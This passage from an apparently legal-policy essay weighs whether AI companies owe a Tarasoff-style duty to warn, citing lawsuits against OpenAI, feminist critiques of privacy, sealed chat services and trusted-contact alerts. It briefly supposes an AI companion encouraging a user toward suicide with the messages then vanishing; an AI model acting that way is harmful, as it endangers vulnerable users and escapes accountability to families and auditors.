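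In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, such as by warning her or telling the police. Confidentiality did not excuse the therapist from this duty, because "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." California later narrowed the duty by statute to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. Other states have adopted their own versions, some of which require therapists to act while others only permit it.

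OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It has made a similar argument in the Florida State University case, adding that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This position is defensible under existing law. A therapist examines a patient and is trained to judge danger, while most of OpenAI's users never deal with its staff. It is also doubtful that all the pupils at a school count as identifiable victims.

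The families can answer that a dozen employees looked at Van Rootselaar's account and considered whether to call the police. American courts sometimes hold people responsible for carelessly performing a protective task they had no duty to begin. OpenAI's position also fits poorly with Altman's call for a privilege like a doctor's or a lawyer's. If OpenAI wants its users' conversations to be as confidential as therapy, it should expect judges to ask whether it also has a therapist's duties. It could instead compare itself to lawyers, who in most states may reveal a client's secrets to prevent a death but do not have to.

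A duty based on what a company knows would also encourage it to know less. If courts made OpenAI pay for a warning its staff missed, but excused Meta because its staff could not read Incognito Chat conversations, every AI company would have a financial reason to prevent its staff from reading chats. Users might welcome the privacy, but legislators should recognize that companies were adding it to avoid liability.

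*Tarasoff* shows that a report to the police may not be enough. The psychologist reported Poddar, and the police let him go. A warning to Tarasoff might have saved her, but an AI company often doesn't know who the intended victim is or how to reach them.

### What privacy can hide

Feminist scholars have long argued that keeping the state out of the home protects the stronger person in it. Catharine MacKinnon argued in *Toward a Feminist Theory of the State* (1989) that a right to privacy shields the place where men most often abuse women, and that the law then treats not intervening there as freedom.

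The legal historian Reva Siegel showed in *The Rule of Love* (1996) how judges came to use privacy to excuse husbands who beat their wives. In the nineteenth century, American courts stopped defending a husband's right to beat his wife, but many still declined to punish the beatings. In *State v. Rhodes* (1868), North Carolina's highest court denied that a husband had any right to whip his wife, but let the defendant off because it thought that "raising the curtain upon domestic privacy" would do more harm than the whipping.

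AI companies could use privacy in the same way. When OpenAI asked Corley to seal the Tumbler Ridge logs, it invoked a dead user's privacy to keep the public from reading what ChatGPT had said. Corley called the chatbot's responses to someone who had identified herself as a struggling minor "a central issue" in the lawsuits. With a sealed system, there might be no logs to release. eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an AI when even its maker cannot see what people asked it. If a companion encouraged a man to kill himself and the messages then disappeared, his family might never find out.

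The comparison has limits, because the user may have good reasons to keep the conversation hidden. EFF gives the example of someone asking a chatbot how to escape an abusive relationship. An abuser with that user's password might also find the record on the company's server. MacKinnon's argument is a reason to examine the company, but it does not show that the company should examine the user's conversations.

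Jeannie Suk's *Criminal Law Comes Home* (2006) describes how prosecutors in Manhattan, after decades of reform, routinely obtained orders that barred a man accused of domestic violence from the home he shared with his partner, even if she wanted him back. The state no longer ignored women's injuries, but it sometimes overrode their decisions about their own lives. An AI company that called the police whenever a user described a violent partner would risk overriding the user's decisions too.

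Even if a conversation were sealed from the company, the phone could keep an encrypted copy that the user, or the user's family after a death, could take to a lawyer. The law firm Edelson, which has an interest in finding such cases, says many families don't realise that they can get a relative's chat logs. A legislature could require companions to save a copy on the device unless the user chose otherwise, though some users would need to be able to erase it quickly. Auditors can also talk to a sealed model from test accounts, as De Freitas's team did when it sent goodbyes to companion apps, but they would find it much harder to reproduce what a companion says after a year with one unhappy person.

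### Help without a report

Sealed processing hides a conversation from the company, but the model still reads every word. It can refuse to help plan an attack, and it can respond to a suicidal user by offering a crisis line, suggesting someone to call, or placing a call if the user agrees. It can do all this without reporting to the company. The crisis procedures in the New York and California companion laws could probably work the same way. But a suggestion alone will not stop everyone. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT suggested professional help to Van Rootselaar more than 500 times.

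A trusted contact adds a person who can act. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets a user name one adult, who must accept within a week. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the situation before OpenAI sends an alert. A sealed companion could do most of this without the staff if the phone itself sent a short message, such as "Please ring Nina tonight." That would produce more false alarms, but an unnecessary call from a friend does far less damage than an unnecessary visit from the police. The user would have to choose the contact carefully, because alerting an abusive partner could put them in more danger.

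Designers could go further and let the sealed system release a conversation to human reviewers if it detected a planned killing. Attestation would let outsiders check the rule that triggered a release, whereas they can't check OpenAI's present criteria. But once a company has built such a mechanism, a government can demand that it look for other things, such as plans for a protest or an abortion. Security researchers and privacy groups raised this objection in 2021, when Apple proposed to check iPhone users' photographs for known images of child abuse before they went to its cloud service. Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

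Without such a mechanism, a sealed companion cannot warn the person its user wants to kill. Nobody monitors homes for murder plots either, and the law accepts that some will go undetected. But a man who describes his plans at home is usually talking to someone who might call the police, which a sealed companion cannot do. The lack of this safeguard is a reason to limit sealed services to adults at first, and to require their models to refuse help with violence as firmly as models that a company can monitor.
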